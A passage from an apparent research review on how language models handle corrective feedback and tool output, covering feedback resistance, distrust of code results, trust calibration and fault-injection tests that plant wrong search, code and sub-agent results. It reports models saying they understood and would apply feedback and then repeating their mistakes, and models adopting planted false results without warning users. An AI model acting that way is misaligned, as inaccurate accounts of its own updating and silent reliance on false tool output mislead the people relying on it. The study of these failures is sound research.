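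Most of the other failures came from bad feedback, which accounted for 25% to 31% of all failures on trivia and MMLU-Pro. In one legal question, the feedback made an insurer's duty to pay depend on the customer's premiums, when the correct answer was that the duty was independent. For multiplication, the feedback used a fixed template that splits each number in two. The study's printed example breaks 19,365 × 12,534 into four partial products that add up to 242,720,910, but gives the total as 242,579,910, which may be only a slip in the illustration.

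Even some cases labelled as resistance do not involve a clear correction. In the study's example, Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback called this a mistake and mentioned a specific cereal that had been the first target for higher yields, without naming it. Scout answered wheat again, but the hint would have been little help to someone who didn't already know which cereal it meant.

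### Possible causes of the plateau

The researchers found that resistance correlated with one factor, the model's confidence. To measure confidence, they drew 50 answers to each question and calculated the entropy of the final answers, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples giving each answer. The entropy is 0 if all 50 agree, 0.33 if they split 45 to 5, and 1.39 if they divide evenly among four answers. Feedback corrected almost none of the initial errors where entropy was low, and 40% to 80% where entropy was high.

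This result is partly circular. The researchers sampled the 50 answers after showing the model its previous answer and the feedback. A model that still gives the same wrong answer 50 times has already resisted the feedback, so low entropy partly measures the resistance it is supposed to predict. They also measured Scout's confidence before any feedback, using the token probabilities of its first answer. That confidence predicted whether the first answer was right, but it was a poor predictor of how much accuracy would improve.

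Three other explanations failed their tests:

- **Familiar subjects.** A model might cling to facts it met often in training. Llama 3.3's results on a trivia set showed no consistent relation to the number of Wikipedia page views for the people and things in the questions.
- **Longer reasoning.** Scout started lower on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication (0.9% against 2.2%), but improved more with feedback.
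- **Particular questions.** Of the 141 multiplications that defeated at least one Llama model, only one defeated all three. The overlap was 2 out of 29 on GPQA and 5 out of 14 on AIME. Impossible questions or wrong answer keys would have produced much more overlap.

When asked about the feedback they had received, the models answered that they understood it more than 95% of the time and that they would update their view more than 96% of the time, but they then repeated their mistakes. A model's agreement with a correction is therefore weak evidence that its next answer will include the correction. The researchers do not claim to know why this happens.

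### More variety and a ban on old answers

The same study tried two remedies on Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The first was to start at temperature 0 and raise it by 0.15 each round. The answers became more varied, but accuracy hardly improved because most of the new answers were also wrong.

The second remedy added a filter. In each round, the model produced 25 answers, and the system discarded any that matched an earlier wrong answer and picked one of the rest at random. If none were left, it picked one of the original 25. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but accuracy still fell short of the researchers' target.

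Part of the gain on multiple-choice questions comes from eliminating options, which raises accuracy whether or not the model has understood the feedback. The filter also indicates how persistently a model can repeat old answers. It fails to reach the right option within four attempts only if, in some round, all 25 samples repeat options that the system has already rejected.

The filter depends on knowing that the earlier answers were wrong. As in the loops with sound checkers, the models never had a right answer to keep, so the study measured only how often they corrected wrong ones. A model that accepted every correction without question would have looked ideal.

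### Checking a correct calculation again

Distrust of a tool can also waste effort without producing a wrong answer. *CoRT* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models that can run Python code while they think. The share of problems on which the model used code rose from 50% to 90% when its reasoning began with a sentence suggesting several calls to Python. But the models often did long calculations by hand before turning to code. They also often recalculated by hand after the code had returned a result, which the paper calls code result distrust. A revised version of the study, *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), describes the underlying problem as a conflict between the model's probabilistic reasoning and the interpreter's exact results.

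To fix this, the researchers changed the reasoning that the models learned from. When a model began a tedious calculation by hand, they inserted a remark that Python could simplify it and the start of a code block. When it began to doubt a result, they inserted "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations." On one competition problem about volumes, the two kinds of hint cut about 5,000 tokens, and the answer was still correct. The researchers kept the passages in which a model checked the logic of its program.

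Language models could not place the hints precisely enough, so people placed them by hand in 30 examples. After training on these, a 32-billion-parameter model generated solutions to 820 further problems. The researchers discarded solutions with a wrong final answer, late use of code or needless distrust, and trained the original model on the rest and the 30 examples. They then used the resulting model to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which also went through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers.

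For comparison, they trained models of both sizes on solutions that contained only the opening suggestion to use Python. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Accuracy (%) | 32 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no code | 77.5 | 48.1 |
| Trained with the opening suggestion only | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Trained with hints against late code and distrust | 81.3 | 56.4 |

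Li and colleagues report improvements of about 4 and 8 points over the original models, which had no interpreter. The models trained with only the opening suggestion improved slightly more, so removing distrust can't explain the gains. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of training examples differed in more than the hints, but it gives no sign that needless rechecking was making the models miss many correct answers.

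Rechecking used extra tokens. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model trained with the hints used 40% to 50% fewer tokens than the one trained with only the opening suggestion, and reached nearly the same accuracy. When the researchers limited the number of tokens, the model trained with hints was more accurate, so rechecking can reduce accuracy when it uses up a limited number of tokens. The hints also reduced the share of code that only verified an earlier result from 68% to 49%, and the rest of the code computed something new.

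### Deciding when to trust the code

Xu and colleagues studied the more serious case, in which a model overrules a correct result and answers wrongly. Two features of the study may affect the rates of overruling reported earlier. A language model judged whether the code's output was correct when counting ignored results, so it could also count results that the answering model had miscopied. The standard prompt for two of the models described the code's result as merely auxiliary and allowed them to disbelieve it.

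Their method, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, requires no training. When the model calls the tool, the method takes the probability of the most likely token at each position in the code. The confidence score for n tokens is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

The threshold is 0.96. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, and the model is certain of 95 and gives the other five a probability of 60% each. The score is 0.975, so the method inserts a sentence expressing great confidence in the code and telling the model to believe the result. With ten such uncertain tokens, the score is 0.950, so the inserted sentence expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or reconsidering the reasoning. Both sentences are in the first person, as if the model had written them, which may make them harder to ignore, given how strongly models responded to the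 reflection label and to edits in their own text.

The method improved the average accuracy of all eight models. The last five columns give the change on each benchmark in percentage points.

| | Average before (%) | Average after (%) | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL-7B | 54.8 | 60.0 | +2.6 | +10.3 | +2.5 | +3.4 | +7.5 |
| Effective TIR-7B | 55.5 | 61.2 | +3.0 | +11.8 | +1.6 | +4.4 | +7.5 |
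| VerlTool-7B | 54.2 | 58.3 | +1.4 | +12.5 | +0.7 | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 56.3 | 61.3 | +1.1 | +16.6 | +1.8 | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| ReTool-32B | 61.7 | 69.2 | +2.8 | +6.3 | +2.4 | +13.4 | +12.5 |
| SimpleTIR-32B | 60.6 | 64.7 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +6.7 | +5.0 |
| ReTool-4B | 32.0 | 37.4 | +4.8 | +7.7 | +4.3 | 0.0 | +10.0 |
| DemyAgent-4B | 51.1 | 55.2 | +8.0 | +5.1 | +1.6 | +3.3 | +2.5 |

The gains varied across problem sets. For the four models with 7 billion parameters, about 40% to two thirds of the total gain came from Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems. Most of ReTool-32B's large improvement came from two small competition sets, where gains of 13.4 and 12.5 points amount to about four more problems solved out of 30 and five out of 40. On the larger MATH-500 and Olympiad sets, most gains were between 1 and 3 points. For the four models whose token counts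 Xu and colleagues list, the method also reduced the average number of tokens by 5% to 11%.

The researchers varied the threshold on the same five benchmarks and found that values between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well. On AIME 2025, a separate set of problems, three models improved by 4.4 to 6.7 points, so the gains probably do not depend on a threshold that happened to suit the original benchmarks. However, some models still overruled correct results despite the inserted instruction to believe the code.

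### When the feedback names the repair

Results from research on user feedback are more favourable. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* compared three levels of feedback on deliberately flawed responses. A flawed response might recommend the wrong software library, or reverse a condition by telling the user to proceed only if a person is not an administrator. The feedback explained how to repair the flaw, described it without giving the repair, or stated only that something was wrong.

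| Flaws repaired (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | Qwen3-8B (small) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| Description of the flaw | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to repair it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

(The small model's rates differ slightly from those given earlier, which come from another part of the study.) The small model gained far more percentage points, but it also had more to repair. Full feedback closed 68% of the gap between the unaided rate and a perfect score for the large model, and 62% for the small one. In natural conversations, it closed 63% for the large model and 36% for the small one. So small models don't seem to make better use of the feedback. Qwen3-8B still left about a fifth of the deliberate flaws in place after being told how to repair them.

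Feedback is easier to use on these tasks than on a problem with one right answer. First, the feedback can state the fix. "Use pandas, not numpy" requires only an edit, whereas the feedback writer in *Feedback Friction* had to withhold the answer, so the model had to work it out again. Second, the rest of the flawed response was usually sound, so one local change was enough, but a mistake early in a calculation can invalidate everything after it.

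The third difference is who made the mistake. Another model wrote the original response, and Gemini 3 Flash planted the flaw on purpose. Neither tested model had reached the wrong claim through its own reasoning, so neither had much reason to defend it. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's tendency to keep an earlier answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model, which suggests that this difference matters.

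The measure of success also rewards compliance. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had addressed the feedback. On deliberate flaws, where the correct repair was known, it agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). On natural conversations, the kappa was only 0.24, and a revision that followed a user's mistaken correction could count as a success.

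The study also found that evaluators can overlook help that a model has used. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared revisions made with and without feedback in cases where only the revision made with feedback had repaired the flaw. For the large model's responses, it preferred the repaired version in 54.6% of the cases with deliberate flaws and 34% of those from natural conversations. A researcher relying on such comparisons could conclude that a model had failed to benefit from feedback when it had made the correction.

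### Less doubt about a tool that may be wrong

Models that reject correct help could be trained to accept more of it. *Feedback Friction* suggests fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues have already trained models to doubt Python less. Such training could also make a model more likely to accept wrong tool output, which models already sometimes do. None of these studies tested this by deliberately giving a model false results before and after the training.

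The hints used by Li and colleagues sensibly discourage only the rechecking of arithmetic. An interpreter, like a sound solver, is more likely to return a wrong answer because the program is faulty than because the calculation is. Accuracy on the five benchmarks offers some reassurance, because the models' programs must have contained ordinary mistakes, yet accuracy stayed close to that of models more inclined to doubt results. But the training examples excluded solutions with wrong final answers, so the models would rarely have seen trust in a false result lead to a mistake.

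The threshold test by Xu and colleagues comes closest to direct evidence. When they set the threshold so low that the model was always told to believe the code, average accuracy fell well below its best level. The interpreter worked properly throughout, so the harm came from trusting the results of bad programs.

The method offers some protection against a bad program if the model was unsure while writing it, but none against a faulty tool, because the confidence score depends only on the code. If the interpreter had returned 16 for the parabola problem instead of 17, the score and the instruction to the model would have been the same.

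## Tests with deliberately wrong tool output

In a fault-injection test, a program replaces the tool's correct output with a wrong one and records whether the model adopts it. The experimenter knows both the right answer and the planted one, and so can distinguish adoption from an unrelated mistake.

### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind, which used 300 generated arithmetic expressions such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three whole numbers and two operations. The numbers, which could be negative, went up to 20 in the easy expressions, 100 in the medium ones and 1,000 in the hard ones. The prompt contained the expression and a calculator's result. For (2 + 3) × 5, which equals 25, the broken calculator might return 21 (one digit changed), 205 (a digit added) or −25 (the sign reversed).

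| Accuracy (%) | No calculator, best prompt | Working calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 |

Part of the drop comes from a change in prompt, because the first column uses each model's best prompt and the last uses a plainer one. When prompted with step-by-step reasoning and worked examples, GPT-3.5 reached 87% with the broken calculator, but Command-R reached only 11%.

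A warning that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, helped the weaker models most. When models reasoned step by step, the warning raised accuracy from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5 and from 60% to 84% for Command-R+, but only from 86% to 89% for GPT-4. Sun and colleagues also tried adding a confidence score for the calculator's result, or a checklist covering its sign, magnitude and digits. Neither did better on average than the plain warning, although both gave the models unrealistic help, because the researchers had calculated the score from the right answer and the checklist matched the errors they had planted.

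In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject a result, and half of the 600 results were correct. Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, their accuracy ranged from 62% for Command-R to 92% for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. They often recognized a wrong result even when they could not produce the right one. But the warnings and other cues also made the smaller models reject many correct results.

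### Fourteen models and three tools

Models in more recent tests call the tools themselves and can call them again if a result looks wrong. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 such models with three tools:

- **Web search.** The models answered 418 factual questions. Another language model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible version named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Two less plausible versions used the answer to an unrelated question ("11") or an invented name ("Teslan Fengrave").
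- **Sub-agent.** A second language model supplied summaries of papers and novels, without the original text. The plausible version replaced a main claim, for example by stating that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention. The other version kept the original claims and added a false one.
- **Code executor.** The models solved 300 arithmetic problems by running Python code. A program multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. With a factor of 1.2, a correct result of 50 could become 60, 41.667, −60 or −41.667. In a more extreme version, the factor ranged from 2.01 to 101.

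The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the final answer used the planted content. For web search, it includes only runs in which the planted answer appeared in the results. Yang and colleagues also calculated the adoption rate on just the questions that a model had answered correctly without tools in at least two of three attempts. They call this the override rate because the tool's answer replaces the model's own, and each adoption it counts is a harmful flip.

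| Average of 14 models (%) | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without tools | 54.7 | 28.8 | 85.3 |
| Adoption, plausible error | 68.0 | 40.1 | 35.5 |
| Adoption, less plausible error | 12.6 (unrelated), 36.9 (invented) | 27.3 | 24.5 |
| Harmful flips, plausible error | 56.4 | 26.8 | 33.5 |

In the web search test, even the most resistant model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, adopted 41% of the plausible wrong answers. Without tools, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving altered search results. In a shorter test of 90 questions, four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted 49% to 59% of the planted answers. The rate was 33% to 40% on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

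Adoption rates with the code executor varied much more, from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. The average was 35.5%, but models adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that had the right sign and only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed.

Several things could explain the higher rate for web search. A model can redo a calculation, but it has no independent way to look up a fact. Some planted answers were outdated ones that a model might have given anyway, which inflates the adoption rate on questions it could not answer alone. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) also found that web search makes models severely overconfident, while tools that verify results keep their confidence closer to their accuracy.

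Only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted planted search or code results included a warning to the user, although the reasoning behind some of the others mentioned a conflict.

### The same wrong number outside a tool call

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the planted content in the prompt, either as information from the user or under a heading that labeled it context. For web search and the sub-agent, adoption was about the same as with a tool call or slightly higher. For arithmetic, adoption fell from 40.2% with a tool call to 1.8% when the number came from the user and 3.8% when it came under the heading. When the number was right, putting it in the prompt in either form lowered accuracy by only about 3 points.

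This is a large effect in favour of putting a numerical result in the prompt, but the conditions differed in more than position and source label. In the tool condition, the model was told to use the executor, wrote the code itself and could run it again. A number in the prompt came without those instructions or any code, which may have encouraged the model to do the calculation itself.

### Longer tasks and two tools at once

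Yang and colleagues repeated the test with plausible errors on harder tasks and smaller groups of models.

| Average (%) | Models | Adoption | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, questions that combine several facts | 3 | 58.9 | 47.3 |
| Sub-agent, questions about long texts | 7 | 94.7 | 91.9 |
| Code executor, word problems with large numbers | 7 | 21.5 | 21.4 |

In the long-text tests, where the rate was very high, the models could not read the text, only the sub-agent's report on it. Without the report, they answered 40% of the four-option questions correctly, so some of the answers that later flipped were probably lucky guesses. With an accurate report they scored 99%, which made trusting it a reasonable policy, even though it failed badly when the report was false.

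The models adopted wrong results much less often on the word problems than in the main test, where they adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that had the right sign, although the errors were the same size and never reversed the sign. The models still differed widely, with the two Gemma models adopting about 2% of the wrong results and DeepSeek V4 Flash adopting 36%.

In another test, six models had to find a literary fact, look up a value for it in a table and then do a calculation with that value. They had two tools, a code executor and either a sub-agent or web search. They solved over 98% of the 54 problems when both tools worked. When both returned planted errors, accuracy fell to 26% with the sub-agent and 20% with web search.

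### Instructions and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models. They told the model to compare the tool's output with its own knowledge (*Compare*), to make one substantially different check if the output conflicted with its knowledge (*Verify*), or to report any unresolved conflict to the user (*Disclose*). They also tested each instruction with correct tool output to measure any loss of accuracy. The table shows accuracy with correct output and how often the models adopted plausible errors.

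| Average of 6 models (%) | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

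Verify is the best compromise, because it reduced adoption with all three tools and barely lowered accuracy. With the code executor, however, half of the average reduction came from GPT-5.4-nano, whose adoption fell from 60% to 31%, while Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer did not improve. Verify also requires extra tool calls, which take time and money.

Compare had a smaller effect on web search than the overall adoption rates suggest. GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 72% to 56%, but under Compare the model received the planted answer on 85 additional questions and adopted it on only 13 of them. On the questions where it received the planted answer under both prompts, adoption fell only from 70% to 67%. Restricting the comparison in this way for all six models reduces the benefit of Compare from 7.8 points to 5.3. When the search results were correct, Compare lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, nearly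 all because of Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

By a rough estimate from those two figures, Compare would raise overall accuracy only if search results were wrong on more than 38% of questions (3.3 / 8.6), even if every adoption it prevented became a right answer. Few people would use a search tool with that error rate.

Labels on the search results had smaller effects. Labeling each result "low reliability" and instructing the model to consider the label lowered average adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. With "high reliability", adoption was 74.9%. It was 71.5% with a numerical reliability of 0.10, and between 71% and 72.4% with a named source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X). Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a clear effect. The researchers added labels only to altered results, so the test did not measure how much a "low reliability" label would reduce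 accuracy when the results are right.

### Further training and steering

Yang and colleagues also trained three models to handle wrong search results better. They tried four methods:

- supervised training on 194 successful answers based on correct search results;
- the same training with 64 additional examples in which a model resisted a planted answer;
- preference training on 327 pairs of responses to a planted answer, in which the preferred response resisted it;
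- reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, whether or not the search results were correct.

The table gives the change in accuracy with correct results, followed by the change in adoption of plausible errors.

| Change in points | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Supervised, with resistance | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
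| Preference | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| Reinforcement | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only preference training reduced adoption in all three models, but the reductions for GPT-OSS and Gemma were too small to distinguish from zero. A Qwen model had written the examples for supervised training, which may be why the other two models lost so much accuracy. The training sets were small, so larger ones might work better. In another method, Gemma 4 12B learned from a teacher model. Its accuracy with correct results fell from 93% to between 59% and 73%, and its adoption rose slightly.

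Steering changes a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it generates text. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations after wrong executor output and its activations after correct output. They then added a multiple of that difference to its activations while the model solved 100 new arithmetic problems.

| Steering strength | Adoption of wrong output (%) | Accuracy with wrong output (%) | Accuracy with right output (%) |
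|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 0 | 58 | 23 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, 0.25 | 45 | 29 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 0 | 46 | 28 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 0.25 | 42 | 29 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 1 | 31 | 27 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B, 0 | 28 | 17 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B, 0.25 | 25 | 7 | 99 |
| Gemma 4 31B, 1 | 23 | 10 | 24 |

With steering at full strength, Qwen3-30B adopted almost no wrong output but also solved almost no problems. Even mild steering made Gemma less accurate when it was given wrong output, although it adopted that output slightly less often. Steering Gemma in the opposite direction, at a strength of −0.5, raised its accuracy with wrong output from 17% to 36%, while adoption hardly changed. Lower adoption is therefore a poor measure of success by itself, because a model can reject one wrong answer and give another.

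### A model's own wrong answer as a hint

The planted answer can also come from the model itself. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) had four open models answer difficult research questions without sources. For each question a model got wrong, they placed its wrong answer in a new conversation as a hint, presented as the model's own earlier message. The hint was either hedged ("My best guess is X, but I'm not sure") or confident ("The answer is X").

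After the hint, the model received no evidence, neutral passages on a related topic, partial evidence that did not contain the right answer, or complete evidence that did. Some models often declined to answer when the evidence was weak, so adoption can be measured as a share of all responses or only of those that gave a definite answer. Below, the figures for all responses combine the four models' separate results.

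| Responses repeating the wrong hint (%) | Hedged, all responses | Confident, all responses | Hedged, definite answers | Confident, definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 72 | 89 | 84 | 95 |
| Neutral | 41 | 63 | 59 | 82 |
| Partial | 24 | 44 | 30 | 53 |
| Complete | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

Confident wording raised adoption with every kind of evidence, by about 20 points when the evidence was neutral or partial. The rates without evidence are less informative because a model would often repeat its own answer even without a hint, and the study has no control for that.

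Part of the effect came from models that would otherwise have declined to answer. With neutral evidence and no hint, Gemma 4 31B declined to answer 383 questions. When a confident but wrong hint preceded the same passages, it still declined 190 of them, but it repeated the hint on 160 and gave a different wrong answer on 31.

In a third wording, the user insisted on the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. With neutral evidence, gpt-oss-120b repeated the wrong answer in 22% of all responses, compared with 63% after its own confident statement. The gap is much smaller when only definite answers are counted, at 68% and 77%. The main change was that the model declined to answer much more often, perhaps because the user had asked for a confirmation it could not give.

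When given complete evidence, three of the models almost never adopted the wrong hints. The exception, Nemotron 3 Nano, repeated 7.5% of hedged hints and 27.5% of confident ones, even though it had been given the right answer. Its accuracy was 73.2% without a hint and 57.2% with a confident one. For this model, leaving a confident wrong answer in the conversation would undo part of the benefit of correct feedback.

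A separate test let Nemotron and Qwen3.5 search for themselves. Placing a decisive passage in the conversation, rather than a neutral one, raised Nemotron's accuracy by 22 points and Qwen3.5's by 51. Nemotron gained less partly because it often kept searching. In 19 of 51 cases, it received the decisive passage at the start but used up its 20 rounds without returning an answer.

Scoring errors can also create a false effect. In Pagadala and colleagues' check of their scoring program, all 800 responses were right, but the program put accuracy at 38.5% without a hint and zero with one. It rejected any answer followed by a source marker, and the hint made the model add that marker every time.

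### How planted errors differ from real ones

A planted error can be harder to detect than a natural one. Yang and colleagues removed the right answer from every search result, so further searches could only support the planted one. On the real web, a wrong page usually appears alongside right ones. The code executor likewise applied the same factor on every run, so repeating the calculation appeared to confirm the mistake.

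Models recover more easily from one-off faults. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested models on mathematics problems in which at most one tool call returned a wrong value. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 21 of 29 affected problems, and all 28 when it had to review its answer before submitting it. With the same review, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 22 of 27 to 27 of 27. When the tool output was correct, each model wrongly questioned it in only one of 31 trials, and the review did not reduce accuracy. But in 11 of the 55 reviewed trials with a wrong value, the model repeated the call and received the true value, which a permanently broken tool would not have returned. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool.

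In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested data analysis with planted errors in the tool output, such as the highest revenue being attached to the wrong shop. These errors lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 points in three agent frameworks. When the error occurred only once, a second attempt without any instruction to verify recovered much of the loss, so Tao and Yin used this plain retry as the baseline for judging verification instructions.

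Planted errors, such as multiplying the output by −1.2, can also be easier to detect than natural ones. Real wrong results usually come from a faulty program run by a working interpreter, and the model that wrote the program may accept them for the same reason that it made the mistake. Sun and colleagues compared their broken calculator with natural errors in a simulated household robot, such as an object detector that mistook a tomato for an apple. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were much less successful at judging the robot's tools, and often rejected output whose mistakes did not affect the task.

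But natural errors do not always mislead models more. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 cases in which a model had the right answer about an image before a tool gave it wrong information. The model then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%), far below the rates of harmful flips for web search and the code executor. The tasks differed, though, and the automatic labels were unreliable. Two rounds of labelling disagreed in 35% of cases about whether the tool was right or whether the image could settle it.

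Fault injection also measures adoption only when the tool is wrong, so it can't show that a model trusts its tools too much overall. The six models in the test of instructions answered about 53% of the search questions correctly on their own and 94% with correct search results. By the reliability formula, searching would make them more accurate if the results were right for more than 56% of questions, even if the models answered all the other questions wrong. The threshold for the code executor is 86%, which a working interpreter easily exceeds in simple arithmetic.

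## What predicts whether a model adopts the answer

Fault-injection tests measure how often a model adopts wrong answers, but that rate can differ greatly between two wrong answers to the same question. A model might accept 137 as the value of 4 × 28 + 15 but reject 216. Two large studies tried to explain such differences by measuring how much probability the model assigned to the supplied answer before seeing it, or how confident it was in the right one.

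### Measuring the model before it sees the answer

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, with roughly 3 to 70 billion parameters. The problems covered eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logical formulas, physics, molecular biology, quantum mechanics and genetics. The arithmetic tests, which are the most detailed, used nine of the models.

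Before showing a model any answer, the researchers measured its prior support and its competence. To measure prior support, they placed a line such as "Answer: 137" after the question and added up the log-probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. To measure competence, they had the model attempt each problem 48 times. They used half of the attempts to check whether the problem was of middling difficulty for that model, meaning that it succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and the other half to calculate the accuracy used in the analysis. Using the same attempts for both would have made problems on which the model got lucky look easier than they were.

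They then supplied the right answer or one of several wrong ones. A near miss was one more than the right answer, and other wrong answers were too high by 10 to 90. They also found each model's typical error, the wrong answer it gave most often in one half of its attempts. They compared that error with wrong answers that were about as far from the right answer but had never appeared in the attempts.

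The supplied answer came either in a sentence from the user or as the result of a tool call. The model's reasoning mode was off, and it had to reply with only the answer. It always saw the supplied answer before giving its own, so these trials don't test the effect of supplying an answer as feedback after the model has responded.

### A model's own typical errors

All nine models adopted their own typical errors more readily than comparable wrong answers. The gap was largest for Gemma 4 31B, which accepted 65.4% of its own typical errors and 6.4% of the others. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted 99% of their own and 63% to 66% of the others. The gap was only 6 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, which accepted nearly everything.

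Some of the apparent adoption of typical errors is not due to persuasion, because a typical error is by definition an answer that the model often gives unprompted. On one set of problems, Llama 3.1 8B ranked its typical error first in 48% of cases before anyone supplied it and in 98% afterwards, so about half of the apparent adoption could have happened without the message. Comparing typical errors with answers that the model never gave in its attempts therefore exaggerates how much more persuasive typical errors are. But adoption also rose steadily with prior support among the wrong answers that the model had never given, which don't have this problem.

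It is rational to accept a plausible answer more readily than an implausible one, as Bayes' rule requires. But this is dangerous when the solver makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a solver gave Gemma 4 31B wrong answers on 20% of problems. Gemma would adopt an error on 13% of all problems if the solver always repeated Gemma's typical errors, and on about 1% if the solver's errors resembled the comparison answers. A test that supplies arbitrary wrong numbers, as the broken calculator did, could miss most of that risk.

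### How much of the earlier belief survives

Prior support affects adoption, but less than it should. Kawada and Kellis compared the odds of each wrong answer against the right one before and after the model saw that wrong answer. Suppose a model's initial odds for one wrong answer are 55 times its odds for another, and the same source supplies each answer in a separate trial. If the source is equally likely to make either mistake, Bayes' rule keeps the ratio at 55, which corresponds to a prior weight of 1. With a weight of 0.35, the ratio shrinks to 55^0.35, or about 4.

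The overall weights in arithmetic were 0.20 to 0.65. In every model, the weight was lower when the answer came from a tool than when it came from a user:

| Prior weight | User | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.11 |
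| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 |

With a tool result, Gemma 4 E4B's earlier preferences among the wrong answers had no effect. The weights were also below 1 outside arithmetic, ranging from 0.13 to 0.69 across 51 combinations of model and domain covering word problems, logical formulas and physics.

A weight below 1 can be rational. If the source is likely to make the same errors as the model, a plausible wrong answer is weaker evidence than an implausible one, which would also narrow the gap between the two. But this can't easily explain the difference between the columns. A calculator is less likely than a person to make a language model's arithmetic mistakes, so a rational model would have a weight closer to 1 for the tool.

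### "My calculator showed" and "I believe"

A tool label also made the models more likely to adopt the same wrong number. This was true of all nine models in arithmetic, and the tool's name ("calc", "python" or "math_eval") made little difference. However, unlike the user trials, the tool trials included a description of the tool and gave its result in a separate message.

The effect of the user's wording is easier to interpret because the number was always in the user's message. All nine models adopted a wrong number more often after "my calculator showed 137" than after "I believe the answer is 137", with a median gap of 17.6 percentage points. When the user added "I'm not fully sure I typed it in right", the adoption rate fell between the other two for eight of the nine models. So part of a tool's advantage comes from the claim that a tool was used, which any user can make.

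Yang and colleagues found a much larger gap in arithmetic, where models almost never adopted a wrong number from the user. Their models could work through the calculation, whereas the models in the larger study had to answer immediately.

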